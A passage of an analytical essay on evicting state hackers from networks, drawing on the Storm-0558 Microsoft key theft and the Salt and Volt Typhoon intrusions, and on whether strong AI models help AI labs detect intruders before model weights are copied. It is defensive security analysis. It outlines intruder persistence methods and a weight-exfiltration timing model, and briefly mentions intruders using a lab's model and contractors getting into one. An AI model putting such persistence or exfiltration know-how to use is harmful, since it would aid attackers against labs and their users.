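Finally, an intruder can come back through a supplier or partner. Salt Typhoon used trusted links between companies to move from one network to another. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* describes a congressional report that found three Chinese state-owned carriers never removed their equipment and network links after losing their US licences. The equipment and links may have helped keep the hackers' infrastructure running.

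### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation.

The group forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys that year after a manual replacement led to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts as well.

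The US State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft on June 15, about a month after the first known access. The department's security staff had written their own alert, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway.

Microsoft first assumed it was dealing with stolen passwords or hacked devices, and took 10 days to realise that the group was forging tokens. By June 27, 11 days after the State Department's report, Microsoft had invalidated the key and everything signed with it. The group immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes, partly by sending deceptive emails.

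Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer, and nine months later had confirmed none. Microsoft suspects a link to an intrusion by the same group between April and August 2021. That intrusion began with an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes the group had hacked the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, which the hacked device could use. The board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys too.

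An AI model that searched Microsoft's code might well have found the flaw that let a consumer key open government accounts. Fixing the flaw would have protected those accounts, but the intruders would still have had a working key to consumer email.

### How eviction works

Eviction usually has five parts:

1. Detect the intruder.
2. Map every machine and account the intruder has reached.
3. Rebuild those machines from trusted copies.
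4. Replace every password and key at about the same time.
5. Watch for the intruder's return.

Defenders have to map an intruder's access before removing it. The agencies warn that partial measures can alert intruders, who may then hide their remaining access better, including in other organisations' networks. Salt Typhoon's hackers often broke into mail servers or administrators' devices to see whether anyone had noticed them. An intruder may therefore learn of an eviction if the security team plans it over its ordinary email.

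Each way of staying needs its own remedy.

| Way of staying | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Stolen password | Replacing it on every account the intruder may have reached |
| Stolen signing key | Withdrawing the key and rejecting everything signed with it |
| Ordinary administration tools | Taking away the intruder's accounts, since there is no malware to delete |
| Extra account or altered setting | Comparing each device with its approved settings |
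| Firmware implant | Installing verified firmware or replacing the device |
| Supplier's access | Closing the connection until the supplier has evicted the intruder too |

If an intruder has k ways back in, and the lab finds each one with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is

q^k

If an intruder has five ways back in and the lab has a 90 percent chance of finding each, the lab will find all five only 59 percent of the time. Raising the chance of finding each to 99 percent would raise the chance of finding all five to 95 percent.

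CISA, NSA and FBI advise Volt Typhoon's victims to assume that the group has every password. Victims should disconnect their network from the internet, reset all accounts, check network devices for unauthorised changes, and reconnect only when their leaders trust the result. The central Windows account that authenticates all the others must be reset twice, because the system also stores its previous password.

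Removing intruders can take a long time, as telecoms companies found with the hacking group Salt Typhoon. In December 2024, US officials had no timeline for removing the group completely, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). AT&T, Verizon and others said they had removed the hackers or contained the incident. Experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* said that such statements describe a single moment, and that the hackers have many ways to return. Searching one telecoms company thoroughly would probably mean examining tens of thousands of machines.

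A year later, Senator Mark Warner said he believed the hackers were still inside and that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* criticises the companies for failing to prove that the hackers were gone. Their absence is hard to prove, so the lack of proof doesn't show that they are still there.

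Intruders should be easier to remove from a lab than from a national phone company, which may have acquired decades of old equipment through mergers. But a lab has thousands of machines for training, often at several cloud providers, and it does not control all of their firmware.

### What a strong model can and cannot speed up

A strong model with access to a lab's logs can detect that an administrator who normally manages printers has started opening files about model storage, then check whether a work order explains it. It can also compare every router's settings with the approved version and draft a map of the accounts an intruder may have used.

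A better model may help most with false alarms. Suppose a lab records 10 million actions a month and its alerts wrongly flag one in a thousand. Staff then have 10,000 false alarms to check, which at 20 minutes each would keep about 20 people busy full-time. If a model could correctly dismiss 95 percent of them, one person could check the rest. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because its staff looked into an alert that might have been another false alarm, and a model would make it practical to look into every such alert.

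However, a model can't read logs that don't exist. Microsoft's records went back 30 days, so investigators could not tell whether the group had been reading email before mid-May. Volt Typhoon spent five years in some networks, and 30 days of logs would cover less than 2 percent of that time. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon also deleted logs. A lab can prevent much of this loss by copying logs to separate storage that administrators can't erase, but it has to start before the intruder arrives.

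Intruders are harder to detect when their activity looks normal. If an intruder uses a researcher's password during working hours to open files the researcher often opens, the log may contain nothing odd. CISA, NSA and FBI say that many organisations have never recorded what normal use of their network looks like. A better model can combine weaker clues, but it may still be unable to tell the intruder from the researcher.

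Firmware often can't be inspected without the maker's help. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend comparing a device's firmware with fingerprints from its maker. This takes little AI, but the maker must publish the fingerprints, and the defender needs a way to read the firmware that an implant can't falsify.

Rebuilding is expensive even when a model does the planning. If a lab's training machines cost $10 million a day, stopping them for two weeks costs $140 million, while competitors keep working. A lab may accept that cost if it has caught an intruder. But if it has found only an unexplained login, it will be tempted to change a few passwords and carry on, which is the kind of partial measure that warns an intruder.

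### Public evidence of spying on the labs

There appears to be no public evidence that a state has broken into a frontier lab's network and reached its model weights. The closest known case involves a recording device at OpenAI. PCWPlus' *Vécépapírba csomagolt lehallgatókészüléket találtak az OpenAI vezetői tárgyalójában* reports that the company found it on September 30, 2026, two days after someone had hidden it in an executive meeting room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television.

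Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, whom the company dismissed (SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). They argued against his release, citing his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). A judge at first kept him in custody, but by late November he was out on bond, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026)). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

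The charge is unproven, and contact with a royal family member doesn't show that a government directed him. Even if he planted the device, it could record conversations but not copy weights.

According to *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026), OpenAI asked its own models what the device was and said its AI tools had helped it conclude that an employee was probably responsible. This suggests that models can speed up an investigation once somebody has found something.

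Other evidence is less direct. According to Constantin, Anthropic's share-listing documents warn that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join, but the warning describes a risk, not an incident. The Russia-linked spies described by Martin misused Claude against other organisations. *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (International Business Times, 2026) covers Google's findings about Chinese hackers who install AI models in breached cloud networks, but those findings don't identify a frontier lab as a victim either.

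States have broken into large technology companies that now develop AI or supply the labs. Google linked Storm-0558 to the group that stole its intellectual property in 2009, long before today's models existed. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for a different state had reached its source code and internal systems. Neither case is evidence that a state obtained an AI model.

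The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the labs have no intruders. Volt Typhoon went unnoticed for years, the labs' reported security level is too low to stop skilled state hackers reliably (Faisal), and a lab that found an intruder might keep quiet while removing it. But none of this shows that any lab has an intruder.

### How an intruder could undo the head start

An intruder could read what the lab's model finds. In 2021, Storm-0558 searched Microsoft's internal documents for information about how its cloud and login systems worked. A similar search at a lab could turn up a list of serious, unfixed flaws. The intruder would not need a good model to find them, and could pass on those in suppliers' products for use against other targets.

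This gives the attacker more time than a published fix does. In the earlier Firefox example, an outsider had at most 18 days between the published fix and the update. An intruder who read the original report, assumed to be two weeks older than the fix, would have had up to 32 days. A lab with a large backlog would expose many flaws for longer. It can reduce the danger by keeping its findings on a separate system.

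An intruder with a researcher's login might also use the new model. The intruder would then have no capability lag and might even get access to a copy without safeguards. Heavy use would probably attract attention, but an intruder could ask for help only with the steps its own model can't do. Such use can go unnoticed for a while, as it did with the contractors who got into Mythos Preview.

The most damaging possibility is that the intruder copies the weights in the first days after training, when the lab has barely begun to search its systems with the new model. The lab can prevent this only if

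time to detect + time to evict < time to copy

In the earlier example, copying the weights at one megabyte a second takes about 23 days. A lab that responded as fast as the State Department and Microsoft did in 2023, taking about a month to detect the intrusion and another 11 days to invalidate the key, would be almost three weeks too late. If the lab limited outgoing data to a tenth of a megabyte a second, copying would take 33 weeks and the lab would stop it in time. Neither limit is low enough to stop an intruder who stays hidden for five years, though the stolen model would be badly out of date by the end of that period.

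A longer lead over open-weight models doesn't change any term in this inequality. Such an intruder could also steal the next model and the one after that. Five years is long enough for ten six-month leads.

### Whether a better model could expose old intrusions

The best counterargument is that a new model may find intruders that every earlier tool missed. Suppose a lab's existing tools have a 2 percent chance each month of detecting a particular intruder. The intruder then has an 89 percent chance of going undetected for six months. If a new model raises the monthly chance of detection to 20 percent, the chance of going undetected for six months falls to 26 percent.

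Stored logs can help a lab find intruders who got in earlier. An intruder in 2024 could test its methods only against the security tools of 2024, and it can't go back and behave more carefully. If the lab has kept the logs where the intruder can't alter them, it can use each new model to search them again for signs that earlier tools missed.

Rebuilding can also remove an intruder that nobody has detected. A lab could set up new machines, accounts and keys on an isolated network and move over only the weights and the software it has checked. If the rebuild removed four of the intruder's ways back in from the example with five, the lab would have to find only one, and its chance of evicting the intruder completely would rise from 59 to 90 percent. A model could reduce the work by writing the setup scripts and checking the software.

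A rebuild fails if the lab keeps old equipment or accounts that the intruder still controls. Microsoft did something similar when it gave a corporate login to an engineer whose device the group already controlled. Rebuilding also does not remove an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service.

Three kinds of evidence would support the reply:

- A lab or government agency describes a real intrusion that a new model found in old logs, after earlier tools had searched the same logs and missed it.
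- Testers hide in a realistic copy of a lab's network for months, using methods that only they know, and then measure how many of their ways back each model finds and how many false alarms it raises.
- A lab rebuilds its most important systems, and outside investigators with full access find no sign of the old intruder over the following year or more.

No lab appears to have published any of these. The second would be the most useful, because without it a lab can't tell how much a clean search lowers the chance that it has an intruder. Suppose a lab thinks that chance is 20 percent, and its new model finds nothing. If tests have shown that the model catches 90 percent of hidden intruders, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If the model catches only 30 percent, the chance is still about 15 percent.
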